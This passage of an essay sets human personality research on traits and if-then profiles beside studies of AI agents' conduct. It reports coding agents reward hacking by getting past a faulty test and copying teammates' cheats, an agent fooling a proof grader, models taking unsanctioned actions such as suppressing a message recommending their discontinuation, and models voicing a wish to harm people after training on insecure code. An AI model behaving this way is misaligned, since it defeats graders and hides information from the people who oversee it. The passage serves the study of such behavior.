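| Threat | Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | Up on average, less consistently |
| Privacy of reasoning | Whether humans can supposedly read the AI's reasoning | Inconsistent |
| Oversight | Whether humans will review its actions | Weak and inconsistent |
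| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned act would work | Small |
| Rule against misaligned acts | Five wordings, from encouraging creativity to forbidding deception | Down with stricter wordings, among the largest effects |
| Independence | Whether to act alone or consult humans | Up with independence, among the largest effects |
| Advice on reasoning | Six wordings | Smaller |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | Differs by developer |
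| Date | Eight dates from 2024 to 2026 | No consistent effect |
| Reasoning tag | Eight names for the section where the AI reasons | Very small |

The figures for goals come from AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*. Järviniemi and colleagues call the first six features strategic because, unlike the other six, they change what a goal-driven agent would gain or risk by misbehaving. Each group accounted for about half of what the features explained, although AISI concedes that a different choice of features might have given a different split.

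Goals and instructions, both of which an operator can control, moved behavior in the expected direction, but the effects were modest. Whether the misbehavior would work mattered surprisingly little. If the models were calculating consequences, it should have been one of the most important features. Järviniemi and colleagues take its small effect as some evidence that the models were not doing this, but note that they conveyed efficacy more subtly than goal conflict, which filled several paragraphs.

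Even the larger effects should be interpreted with caution. The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of the workplaces, so they reworked them until some appeared. They tested each change on random combinations of features, which makes the comparison between features fairer but does not make the settings typical of ordinary use. Four of the workplaces were also ambiguous. In one, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned even if the model stops to ask a reasonable question. Without those four, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

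### Described places and life events

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changed the situation only by describing it in words. Four models and two agent frameworks first answered a standard personality questionnaire, the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, which scores each of five traits from 12 to 60. Each system then answered it again after being told that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or going through one of six life events, such as marriage or unemployment.

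Bad events had large effects on trait scores. When given a description of a divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored up to 9.3 points higher on extraversion after a new relationship or a marriage. AutoGen, a framework running on GPT-4o-mini, scored nearly 20 points lower on conscientiousness in several of the places tested, while GPT-4o-mini by itself typically dropped about 2 points there.

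Some of the published numbers cannot be right. The text reports that Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness fell by more than 12 points after a divorce, but the detailed table lists slight increases in both. In the same table, Claude's figures are the human figures multiplied by a constant for each trait, about 1.3 for openness and 1.4 for conscientiousness, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b shows the same pattern with other constants. Independent measurements would not follow this pattern, so these figures are not evidence of how the two models respond. For places, every model's coefficient in the detailed table is smaller than its standard error, so there is no clear effect.

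The prompt told the models to immerse themselves fully in the situation and suggested that it might influence their answers. A model that follows instructions will then answer as a recently divorced person might. This shows that describing a situation can change what a model reports about itself, but the models in these tests only filled in a questionnaire.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports much larger effects on conduct. Reward hacking means passing by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent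 cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labeled as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that tempted one member of a team probably tempted the others too. When Vaid planted the cheat in a later experiment with the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the cheating rate rose from 44% with no cheat in the record to 96% with one.

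That 44% itself depended on the situation. Vaid traced most of the early cheating in teams to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence.

Labeling cheats as rejected did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. This suggests that agents used the record as instructions as well as a sign of approval, since it contained working code for getting past the test. Honest warnings in the team chat worked better. When an unlabeled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

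Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when they moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. So whether agents cheated depended on the problem as well as on their neighbors.

### Whether every agent responds alike

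Such results are averages, so they don't show that any agent in the same position would have done the same. Suppose a change in the situation raises cheating from 0 to 50% across a group of models. Every model might now cheat half the time, or half of the models might always cheat while the others never do. To find out, a researcher has to observe each model repeatedly in both conditions. Darley and Batson saw each seminarian only once, so nobody knows whether a late student who stopped would always have stopped or was acting on a whim. Their study therefore doesn't support the lesson that Academy 4SC's *The Good Samaritan Experiment* draws for school students, that "Personality doesn't really affect helping behavior".

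Vaid's headline figures all come from gpt-5.6-luna, the model used for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents in the experiments. Thousands of copies of one model cannot show how models differ, but the last three experiments do compare models. The rates below show how often three of those models cheated as the number of accepted cheats in the record rose.

| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
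| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

All three respond, but by different amounts. With an honest record, gpt-4.1 cheated less often than gpt-5.6-terra, though with 78 agents in each condition the gap could be chance. After one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated much more often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even in the study's strongest situation, where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 of those cases.

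This does not necessarily mean that Claude models resist bad influences in general. Vaid points to another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. That study used different models and a different setup, but the contrast is a reason not to rank developers on one kind of task. Agents in the same swarm can also behave differently. tbreak reports an experiment with mathematical proofs in which one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader and the trick spread through a shared library. Some agents adopted it, while about 24% audited the fakes, warned their peers or filed complaints. However, the agents had not all seen the same things by then, so their situations were not identical.

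Yu and colleagues also report results for each system, though the figures for two of the four models are unusable. Their clearest evidence of different responses comes from personas. They told GPT-4o-mini to be low, medium or high in neuroticism, then described a divorce. Its neuroticism score rose by 6.2 points under the low setting and 3.6 under the medium one, but fell by 2.7 under the high one. Part of this difference is due to the scale, because the high persona started at about 55 out of 60 and had little room to rise.

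The AISI study offers the widest comparison. For the averages in the earlier table, Järviniemi and colleagues assumed that each feature had the same effect on every model in a group of similar capability. When they fitted the models separately, that assumption proved wrong for some features. More filler made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and had almost no effect on Google's, so pooling them would partly cancel out real effects. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on the Claude 4.5 models, mostly because of the chip-purchase email. These models almost always sent it when there was no conflict, but often asked for clarification when there was.

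The models also differed in which workplaces they misbehaved in. The table shows rates of unsanctioned behavior for three models in three workplaces.

| Model | Does not send the requested email | Fails to flag a wrong automated decision | Suppresses a message recommending its discontinuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 30% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 17% | 25% |

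Each model has the highest rate in one column. For the email, the choice of model matters far more than the presence of a feature that multiplies the odds by 1.5. But neither a ranking of the models nor a ranking of the workplaces would predict these nine numbers well. Some of the differences may reflect skill or confusion, such as when a model fails to notice that a decision was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that comparisons between models are the least certain part of their results.

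## The case for if-then profiles

Trait theorists who average behavior over many situations discard the person-by-situation interaction along with the noise. Mischel and Shoda argue that this interaction belongs in any description of a person. They compare the two approaches to studying climate and studying weather. Averages usefully show that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only averages would learn little about why the weather changes and could not forecast it.

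### Five situations at a summer camp

Mischel and Shoda worked with Jack Wright to test their idea at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. The children had behavior problems, Mischel explains, particularly with aggression and self-control. Researchers at a camp can watch the same people for weeks, as Newcomb had done half a century earlier, but this team also had video cameras and computers.

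They first had to decide what to count as a situation. Earlier researchers had mostly used places and activities, such as the dining hall, woodworking or an arithmetic test, which Mischel and Shoda call nominal situations. A boy may behave the same way at every woodworking session, but that tells us little about what he will do anywhere else. A psychological situation is something that matters to the person, such as being teased or praised. Teasing can happen at woodworking, in the dining hall and back at school, so a child's response to it may carry over to places where nobody has observed him.

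To find out which features mattered at this camp, the researchers asked children and staff to describe campers who were typical examples of some kind of behavior. They recorded the descriptions and picked out the qualifying phrases, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". A statistical grouping of these phrases brought out two features: whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers then chose five situations that combined these features, happened often and were easy to record objectively:

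- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult gave the child a "time out", a temporary ban from the group's activity
- another child made a friendly approach
- an adult praised the child

Observers unobtrusively followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. Whenever one of the five situations occurred, they recorded how the child responded, for example with verbal aggression, whining or compliance.

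The researchers then converted each child's rate of a behavior into a standard score within each situation. Suppose that children on average respond with verbal aggression to warnings 10% of the time (with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points) and to teasing 40% of the time (with a standard deviation of 10). A girl who responds aggressively to warnings 20% of the time and to teasing 30% of the time scores +2 for warnings and −1 for teasing. Like the average child, she is aggressive more often when teased than when warned, but she responds aggressively to warnings unusually often for a child in the group.

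The researchers split each child's encounters into two non-overlapping samples, drew a profile from each, and correlated the two. Child 9's verbal aggression was more than two standard deviations above the norm when an adult gave a warning, but lower than most children's when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive in response to friendly approaches and not especially aggressive after warnings. The two profiles correlated at 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28.

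The table gives the average correlations for all the children. In its last column, the researchers used only the three unpleasant situations.

| Behavior | Profile stability, all five situations | Profile stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | not computed | 0.32 |

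All four averages for the five situations were statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers could not compute one for physical aggression because only one child was physically aggressive after praise all summer. For the unpleasant situations, the figures for whining and prosocial talk could be due to chance. The other figures for these situations are more impressive because they show that children differed predictably even in how they responded to teasing versus a warning.

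### Why a trait view predicts zero

A pure trait view predicts an average profile stability of zero. On this view, each child stays a fixed distance above or below the norm, so the profile is a flat line plus random variation, and that variation should not correlate between the two samples.

A trait theorist could allow a child's distance from the norm to vary between situations. If warnings bring out differences in aggressiveness more than praise does, aggressive children will be furthest above the norm after a warning, and their profiles will all have the same stable shape even though only one trait is involved. An average stability of 0.47 does not rule this out. Child 9 fits this explanation poorly, because a single strong trait should not put the same child far above the norm in one situation and below it in another. But the researchers picked Child 9 as an illustration.

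The correlations for single children are also very uncertain. With only five situations in a profile, two sets of random numbers will have a correlation of at least 0.88, positive or negative, about one time in 20. Child 28's correlation of 0.49 would therefore be unremarkable by itself, and the evidence for stable profiles comes from the group average.

A stability of 0.47 for verbal aggression suggests that the shape of a child's profile in one sample accounts for roughly 22% (0.47 squared) of the variation in its shape in the other. For prosocial talk the figure is about 4%. More observation would raise these correlations, because averaging reduces noise in profiles as it does in trait scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, profiles based on twice as many encounters would correlate at about 0.64 for verbal aggression and 0.32 for prosocial talk, if the children themselves did not change.

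Stable profiles may also account for some of the low correlations between situations that Newcomb and others found, as in the invented population 2.

### Students who felt consistent

Most people think of themselves and their friends as having broad traits, despite the low correlations. In 1974, Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested that both the intuition and the studies could be right. Perhaps some people are consistent in a given trait and know it, and researchers had pooled them with people to whom the trait does not apply. Bem and Allen found some initial support for this.

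Mischel and Peake ran a more thorough test with the 63 Carleton College students whose conscientiousness they had observed on campus. Undergraduates had chosen the behaviors and settings in advance, so the categories came from people like those in the study. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than students who considered themselves variable, but they were more stable within each type of situation.

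Mischel and Shoda later calculated if-then profiles from these data. Profile stability was close to 0.5 among students who saw themselves as consistent and negligible among the rest. A student who always takes careful lecture notes and always leaves the dormitory kitchen dirty may feel consistent because she sees both habits as typical of her.

This result partly repeats the earlier one. If some students behave less randomly than others, they will have both higher stability within situations and higher profile stability. But less randomness should also have made them more consistent across situations. The researchers found no sign of that, but with only 63 students in two groups, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

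### One network, different acts

Mischel and Shoda explain the profiles with a theory called the Cognitive-Affective Personality System. It describes personality as a network of five kinds of units:

- encodings, the categories a person uses for themselves, other people and events, such as "this is an insult"
- expectancies and beliefs, including beliefs about what an action will lead to and whether one can carry it out
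- affects, meaning feelings and bodily reactions
- goals and values
- competencies and self-regulatory plans, meaning what a person is able to do and their strategies for doing it

People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units are connected. An active unit can excite or inhibit the units connected to it. Mischel and Shoda give the example of someone waiting for the results of medical tests. Certain details lead her to see the situation as a threat to her health, which makes her anxious. The anxiety makes her look for more such details, which strengthens her sense of threat. She also believes that she can't control the outcome, so she expects the worst and becomes defensive. Another patient may notice the same details but not associate them strongly with a threat.

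The network stays much the same from day to day, unless the person learns something new or changes biologically. Behavior varies because different situations activate different parts of it. For example, suppose a woman gets irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her, and a man gets irritated when people tell him personal stories. In one office, colleagues hardly talk, and in another they constantly confide in each other. We can model each person's irritation as the sum of the links that the situation activates.

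| Invented example | Link from being ignored | Link from hearing personal stories | Irritation in the quiet office | Irritation in the talkative office | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Man | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third colleague | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The woman and the man have the same average irritability but opposite profiles. The third colleague is twice as irritable on average, although nothing in the calculation represents general irritability. An observer who recorded only averages would say this colleague has an irritable trait. That would be an accurate description, but the cause would be two separate sensitivities.

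Mischel and Shoda simulated a larger version of this on a computer, with 100 people in 15 situations. The average profile stability was 0.66, and it exceeded 0.20 for 90 of the 100. The simulated people also differed in their average behavior, again without any unit for a general disposition. Each simulated person had a fixed network, so some stability was bound to appear, and Mischel and Shoda note that its size depends on how much randomness they put in. The simulation shows that one mechanism can produce both averages and profiles, but it isn't evidence that people have such a mechanism.

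In this theory, a psychological situation also depends on how the person interprets events. If someone spills milk on a teenager in the cafeteria line, he may take it as teasing, which makes it the same kind of situation for him as an actual taunt. Another student would see an accident. This could explain why someone seems to overreact. However, a theorist who can decide afterward how a person saw the situation can explain away any inconsistency. The camp researchers avoided this by choosing the five situations first and recording events that anyone present could see.

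### Later tests in everyday life

More recent studies have mostly replaced observers with questionnaires that people answer several times a day. Instead of a profile over separate situations, researchers can then estimate a contingency, which is how strongly a person's state changes with some feature of the situation:

state = aᵢ + bᵢ × feature + noise

Here aᵢ is person i's level when the feature is at zero, and bᵢ is the contingency. Researchers often set the feature's zero point to the person's own average. If the feature is how sociable an occasion is and the state is extraversion, someone with a large b becomes much more talkative at parties, while someone with a b near zero is about equally talkative everywhere.

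*Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states* (Kuper, Breil and colleagues, 2022) combined five studies with a total of 952 participants and 32,052 reports, or about 34 per person. Participants rated their situations on eight features, called DIAMONDS, that include duty, adversity and sociality. They also rated their current state on the Big Five, the most widely used set of broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

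Contingencies varied substantially from person to person, so the average response to a situation does not describe everyone. The average reliability of the individual estimates was 0.47, which limits their correlation with any other measure to about 0.69, the square root of 0.47. The stability of the contingencies over a short period was 0.43. The researchers estimated it with a method that separates lasting differences from measurement error, so collecting more reports would not raise it much. For comparison, Fleeson found that people's average behavior correlated at about 0.9 from week to week.

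Contingencies had only weak and inconsistent links to people's average states, trait questionnaire scores and happiness. Supporters of if-then profiles can argue that contingencies capture something trait scores miss, but noisy estimates would also produce weak links. And a measure that is unrelated to everything else has not yet been shown to be useful.

Kuper and colleagues examined whether contingencies are general and found that they fell into four groups. One group, for example, concerned how people's positive states changed when a situation involved problems, and another how those states changed when it offered rewards. People therefore do not have dozens of unrelated sensitivities. A trait theorist might even call the four groups conditional traits.

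These studies have a weakness that the camp study did not, because the same person rates both the situation and their own state at the same moment. Someone in a bad mood may describe the meeting as hostile and themselves as tense, and people who do this more than others will seem to have a stronger contingency. Niclas Kuper notes in the description of *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, a project that began in 2024, that almost all earlier work relied on a single method, often self-report. He plans to measure the contingencies of about 525 people in three ways: 18 days of daily-life reports, 40 first-person videos in which participants say what they would do, and 20 laboratory encounters with trained role-players. If different people seem to respond strongly to competition or criticism depending on the method, contingencies will look more like habits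 of filling in questionnaires.

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) separated the situations people encounter from how they interpret them. Two commuters in the same traffic jam can be in different psychological situations if one feels trapped and the other enjoys the music. In the laboratory part of the study, 189 people joined six weekly online group discussions that followed a fixed protocol, and filled in questionnaires about every 15 minutes. Since everyone encountered much the same thing, differences in their ratings came mostly from interpretation. In the other part, 1,596 people reported on their daily lives, including who they were with, where they were and what they were doing.

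Bauditz and colleagues found in both parts of their study that people's states changed with their view of the situation, with small to medium effects. This supports Mischel and Shoda's emphasis on interpretation. In daily life, however, the links also depended on the company, the place and the activity, and some of them reversed. For someone who finds an occasion sociable, it may therefore matter whether they are with a partner or with colleagues. These nominal features had more influence than a strict focus on psychological ones would suggest. But the reported links are for the average participant, so they do not show whether each individual has a lasting pattern of their own.

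### What trait theorists make of modest stability

Trait theorists can accept all of this. *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality*, a short review of the if-then research, presents profiles as a second form of stability alongside stable differences in average behavior. The dispute is about how much profiles add to those averages.

One way to measure this is to ask how far to trust the bumps in a profile when predicting what someone will do next. If scores vary equally in both samples, the best straight-line prediction is

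predicted score = individual's average + stability × (observed score − individual's average)

The camp data support a stability of about 0.47 for verbal aggression, on a scale where zero means predicting a boy's average in every situation, as a pure trait theorist would, and 1 means taking his profile at face value. So if his score after warnings is one standard deviation above his own average, we should expect it to be about half a standard deviation above next time. For prosocial talk, we should expect only a fifth of the difference to remain, and predicting the average would do almost as well.

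A trait theorist can reasonably conclude that profiles are worth the trouble for only some behaviors, and that researchers have to show their value for each behavior separately. Profiles also require far more data, and few employers can watch an applicant for 167 hours. David Funder writes in his W. W. Norton textbook that people choosing a roommate or an employee mostly need to know how the person will act in general, since behavior at any given moment will always depend on the circumstances.

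Funder also thinks people differ in how consistent they are. In W. W. Norton's *PEOPLE ARE INCONSISTENT*, another part of the textbook, he cites several studies that link consistency to maturity and good mental health. Mischel seems to think the opposite, that adapting well depends on making fine distinctions between situations and that responding in the same broad way everywhere is a handicap.

The two views conflict less than they appear to. A mature adult can be quiet at funerals and lively at parties, as most people are, and still be livelier than most people at both. This person makes distinctions in Mischel's sense and also ranks consistently relative to other people. The views conflict only when someone departs from the usual pattern, for example by being livelier than most at parties and much more subdued than most at work. Whether such a departure is a weakness or a skill probably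 depends on the reason for it.

### One persona in four conversations

Research on language models uses similar words for different things. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models psychological questionnaires repeatedly and found stable response profiles that differed from model to model. These "signatures" are patterns of scores across questionnaire scales, so they are closer to a list of traits than to if-then profiles. Models were also harder to identify from their answers when the questionnaires were in different languages. The study leaves open whether the answers predict conduct.

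In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) kept an agent's persona fixed and changed the situation. They told the agent that it was, for instance, highly extraverted or introverted, and had it talk to a second agent that had no persona. Across four settings, the first agent answered casual questions, demanded a refund from a seller, chose which artworks to save from a museum fire, and comforted someone in distress.

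In a language model's ratings of the conversations, high and low personas differed most clearly in the casual chat and the museum task, and less in the refund dispute and when comforting someone. For the two tasks that required a decision, Han and colleagues also recorded how often the agents reached agreement.

| Persona | Agreement in the refund dispute | Agreement about the artworks |
|---|---|---|
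| Extraverted | 10% | 80% |
| Introverted | 20% | 40% |
| Highly neurotic | 0% | 90% |
| Emotionally stable | 10% | 30% |
| Agreeable | 20% | 90% |
| Disagreeable | 0% | 70% |

The extraverted agent agreed more often than the introverted one about the artworks and less often about the refund. The order of the neurotic and stable agents also reversed between the two tasks. An if-then profile would produce this kind of crossing, but all the rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be with ten conversations per persona and task. If so, each reversal depends on a single refund dispute. The agents' choice of words hardly changed. By a standard word-counting method, agreeable agents used positive emotional language at almost exactly the same rate in the angry dispute as in the friendly chat.

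Han and colleagues conclude that the variation was coherent adaptation to each setting rather than random fluctuation. Their results show sensitivity to context, but to show a stable profile, they would have had to repeat the conversations and check whether each persona differed from the others in the same way each time.

Adapting to context is also different from adapting as a particular person would. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) reports that about 72 to 74% of the variation in trait-related language in Reddit posts was within individual writers rather than between them. Language models with persona prompts were "state-blind", meaning they did not track the changes that came with context. A model may therefore become more businesslike in a negotiation, as most speakers would, without reproducing how the person it imitates would change.

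Another way to compare the influence of personas and situations is to divide up the variation in answers. *Measure what Matters* (2025) did this with situational judgment tests, in which the respondent reads about a concrete situation and chooses among courses of action. The scenario accounted for about 39% of the variation and the persona for just under 4%. The remaining 57% or so combines noise with each persona's particular responses to particular scenarios. If-then profiles could account for most of that remainder or none of it, so the result doesn't establish situationism.

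### Personality inside the model

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, looked for the same patterns in the internal activity of two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They prompted each model to show one end of a Big Five trait and then the other while it answered questions on 30 topics, such as parenting or fashion. They counted a neuron (one of the model's small computing units) as a persona neuron for a topic if how often it was active differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two prompts.

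The neurons involved in a trait differed a lot from topic to topic. For a single trait, the activity patterns of the two most dissimilar topics were about as far apart as those of two different traits, while related topics had similar patterns. In another test, with 1,200 questions on each of four topics, activity clustered by topic. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing the recurrence that Mischel and Shoda looked for, because new questions of the same kind activated the model in a similar way.

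However, the clusters may partly reflect the subject matter, because a model's activity will differ between parenting and fashion whatever its personality. The researchers also used a method that finds the directions that best separate labeled groups, which makes distinct clusters more likely to appear. A test of steering Llama's personality gives some reassurance. When the researchers used the neurons for similar topics, another model rated the result 9.59 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for a method that ignored topics. The gain is small, but both scores were near the maximum.

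Even if the clusters are real, they are not individual profiles, because Wei and colleagues did not check how each model differed from what is usual for models on a topic. They found that Llama expressed neuroticism less strongly than it usually does when the topic was history and nostalgia. If every model does the same, this is an effect of the topic and is not distinctive of Llama. Topics are also closer to nominal situations than to psychological ones, because a conversation about parenting, for example, may involve praise, criticism or a request for help.

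Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, found something closer to a trait. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, each pair showing two opposite reactions to one situation, and looked for a feature that was active in one reaction but not the other. They then turned that feature up or down while the model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave advice on a separate set of everyday situations.

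Turning up the extraversion feature raised the share of extraverted choices from 45% to 66%, and turning it down lowered the share to 40%. For neuroticism, the share rose from 21% to 44% when the feature was turned up and fell to 10% when it was turned down. The share for openness barely changed, going from 52% to 54% at most. The model still gave usable answers at least 94% of the time. The same changes had mixed effects on a separate test of social skills. Greater agreeableness, for instance, improved anger management but weakened some skills that call for self-assertion.

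One internal feature can therefore shift a model's choices across many situations, which supports the trait view. But the reported scores are averages over all the situations, so they could hide large shifts in some and none in others. Zhang and colleagues also pooled their pairs from many situations, so their search favored features that worked across situations. Wei and colleagues searched within topics and found differences between them. A model could easily have both general traits and situation-specific patterns, just as the children at the camp had both averages and profiles.

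None of these studies shows that an AI agent has a stable if-then profile in its conduct. The best hint of one comes from the AISI experiments. Averaged over the three workplaces compared earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 had the same rate of unsanctioned behavior, about 31%. But Claude Haiku 4.5's unsanctioned behavior was mostly withholding the requested email, while GPT-4.1's was entirely failing to flag the wrong automated decision. AISI collected far too many runs for chance to plausibly explain this difference. However, each workplace is a nominal situation, like the camp's dining hall, and there were only 11 of them. Nobody has shown that Claude Haiku 4.5 would also hold back in a different workplace where a user asks for something questionable.

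## What counts as the person and what as the situation for an AI agent

Each child at Mischel and Shoda's summer camp was clearly one individual, whom observers could follow from woodworking to the dining hall. AI agents have no such obvious boundaries, and researchers have drawn them in different places. AISI compared models, Han and colleagues compared personas, and Vaid mostly observed copies of a single model in different surroundings. Researchers must decide what counts as an individual before they can divide behavior into person, situation and interaction, and the same data can be evidence for traits or for situations depending on that decision.

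### Four candidates for the person

There are at least four reasonable choices:

- the trained weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that every copy of a model shares
- the weights together with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or company places ahead of anything a user types
- the assistant persona, the character that a developer trains the model to play
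- one running instance with its memory, such as a single conversation, or an agent that has kept notes on one company's work for months

Philosophers have asked what the individual would be if language models had minds. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews David Chalmers's answer. He rejects the weights, partly because they stay fixed during a conversation while an instance changes. He also rejects any particular piece of hardware, because many machines may contribute to one conversation. He therefore considers the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever it runs. But some services switch from a standard model to a reasoning model partway through. Chalmers would count the whole thread as one individual, while *Where is the Mind?* argues that the switch introduces a second.

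*How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, favors telling agents apart by their psychological features. That may suit a court, but it would make a study of character circular. If lasting psychological features define the agent, one that changed enough would count as a different agent, so no agent could turn out to be inconsistent.

The choice matters most for the system prompt. Suppose two models each run with two system prompts, and the table shows how often each model reports its mistakes under each prompt.

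| Invented example | Prompt that stresses care | Prompt that stresses speed |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 50% |
| Model Y | 80% | 40% |

If the weights are the person, the prompt is part of the situation. Model X averages 70% and model Y 60%, so the person accounts for about 6% of the variance and the situation for 94%. If the person is the weights together with their prompt, the table contains four individuals, and differences between them account for all of the variance. A situationist could cite the first analysis and a trait theorist the second, although both analyses use the same numbers.

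Memory raises the same problem. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and has no built-in memory between sessions. Ada's software makes up for this by inserting text: a fixed statement of identity, eleven values with notes on how each can go wrong, sample replies from real sessions, and relevant memories. If the weights are the person, everything that distinguishes Ada from other copies of Claude Sonnet is part of the situation. But if the person is the running agent, Ada could remain the same person after moving to another company's model, which its design allows.

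A workable rule is to count as the person whatever stays the same across the runs one wants to predict. A company deciding which model to license should treat the weights as the person and test them with many prompts. Once it has chosen a prompt, it is better to treat the model and prompt together as the person. Someone who relies on an agent with six months of notes needs to know how that particular agent behaves, because it may no longer behave like a fresh copy.

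### A character chosen in training

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make the case for treating the assistant persona as the person. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. To continue a story or a forum argument well, the model has to represent the people in it, including what they want and believe, so it learns to simulate many characters. In post-training, developers reward the responses they prefer, which on this account mostly refines one character, called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, even if the model itself has none.

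The version on a discussion forum, *the persona selection model*, gives a more formal statement. After pre-training, the model has a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example, an input x with an output y, then serves as evidence, roughly as in Bayes' rule:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × chance that this character would answer x with y

Suppose there is a 95% chance that the Assistant is competent and a 5% chance that it is malicious. A competent character would respond to an ordinary request with insecure code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 90% of the time. One example of insecure code would then raise the probability of malice to 83%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it equally often, and the example would not change the probability. Real training moves a model much less per example, but experiments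 have found effects in this direction. Models trained to write insecure code began to say in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. This did not happen when researchers reworded the training requests to ask for insecure code.

These results support the idea of broad traits, because training in one narrow situation changed behavior in situations that had little in common with it. Hartshorne and May's doctrine of specificity would not have predicted this.

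However, in Marks and colleagues' account, post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than one consistent character, and the text the model reads during a run narrows the range further. They use this to explain why a model can comply with harmful requests after reading a long prompt full of examples of an assistant doing so. They say the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant does whatever users ask.

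When an agent behaves differently in a new situation, it may have kept the same character, or the situation may have brought out a different one. An if-then profile could look identical in both cases. Checking unrelated behavior would be one way to tell them apart. An agent that merely gives way under pressure should keep its other habits, but a different character should differ in many ways at once.

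Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether understanding the Assistant is enough to understand the system. At one extreme, the model is like a neutral operating system that runs the Assistant. At the other, it has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. In between, a simple mechanism might switch to whichever character keeps the user most engaged, although no single character has that aim.

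In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished message in the user's voice, in which a coin toss would decide Claude's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude tends to like, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 such messages, the version of the model without post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. Something like the Assistant's preferences therefore affects what the model writes even when the Assistant is not speaking.

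A rival suggestion is that the weights carry only a temperament, which makes some personalities more likely than others, and that a personality forms only once an agent has run long enough to settle into stable habits. Two agents with the same weights could then develop different personalities, as identical twins do despite sharing their DNA. One might become guarded after months with a hostile team, while the other became easygoing. A short test of the model under a generic prompt would reveal little about either agent's personality. This suggestion is speculative, and testing it would require running many agents with the same weights for a long time to see whether lasting differences emerge between them.

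Zhang and colleagues locate the person in the internal features that they turned up and down. To check that these features responded to meaning and not to particular words, they reworded all the reactions they had used to find the features. The conscientiousness feature had been active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones. After the rewording, those counts were 349 and 20. The neuroticism feature held up less well, and the difference between its two counts shrank from 274 to 151. Features like these may explain where a trait comes from, but five features in one model cannot show how that model differs from others.

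### Why published variance shares conflict

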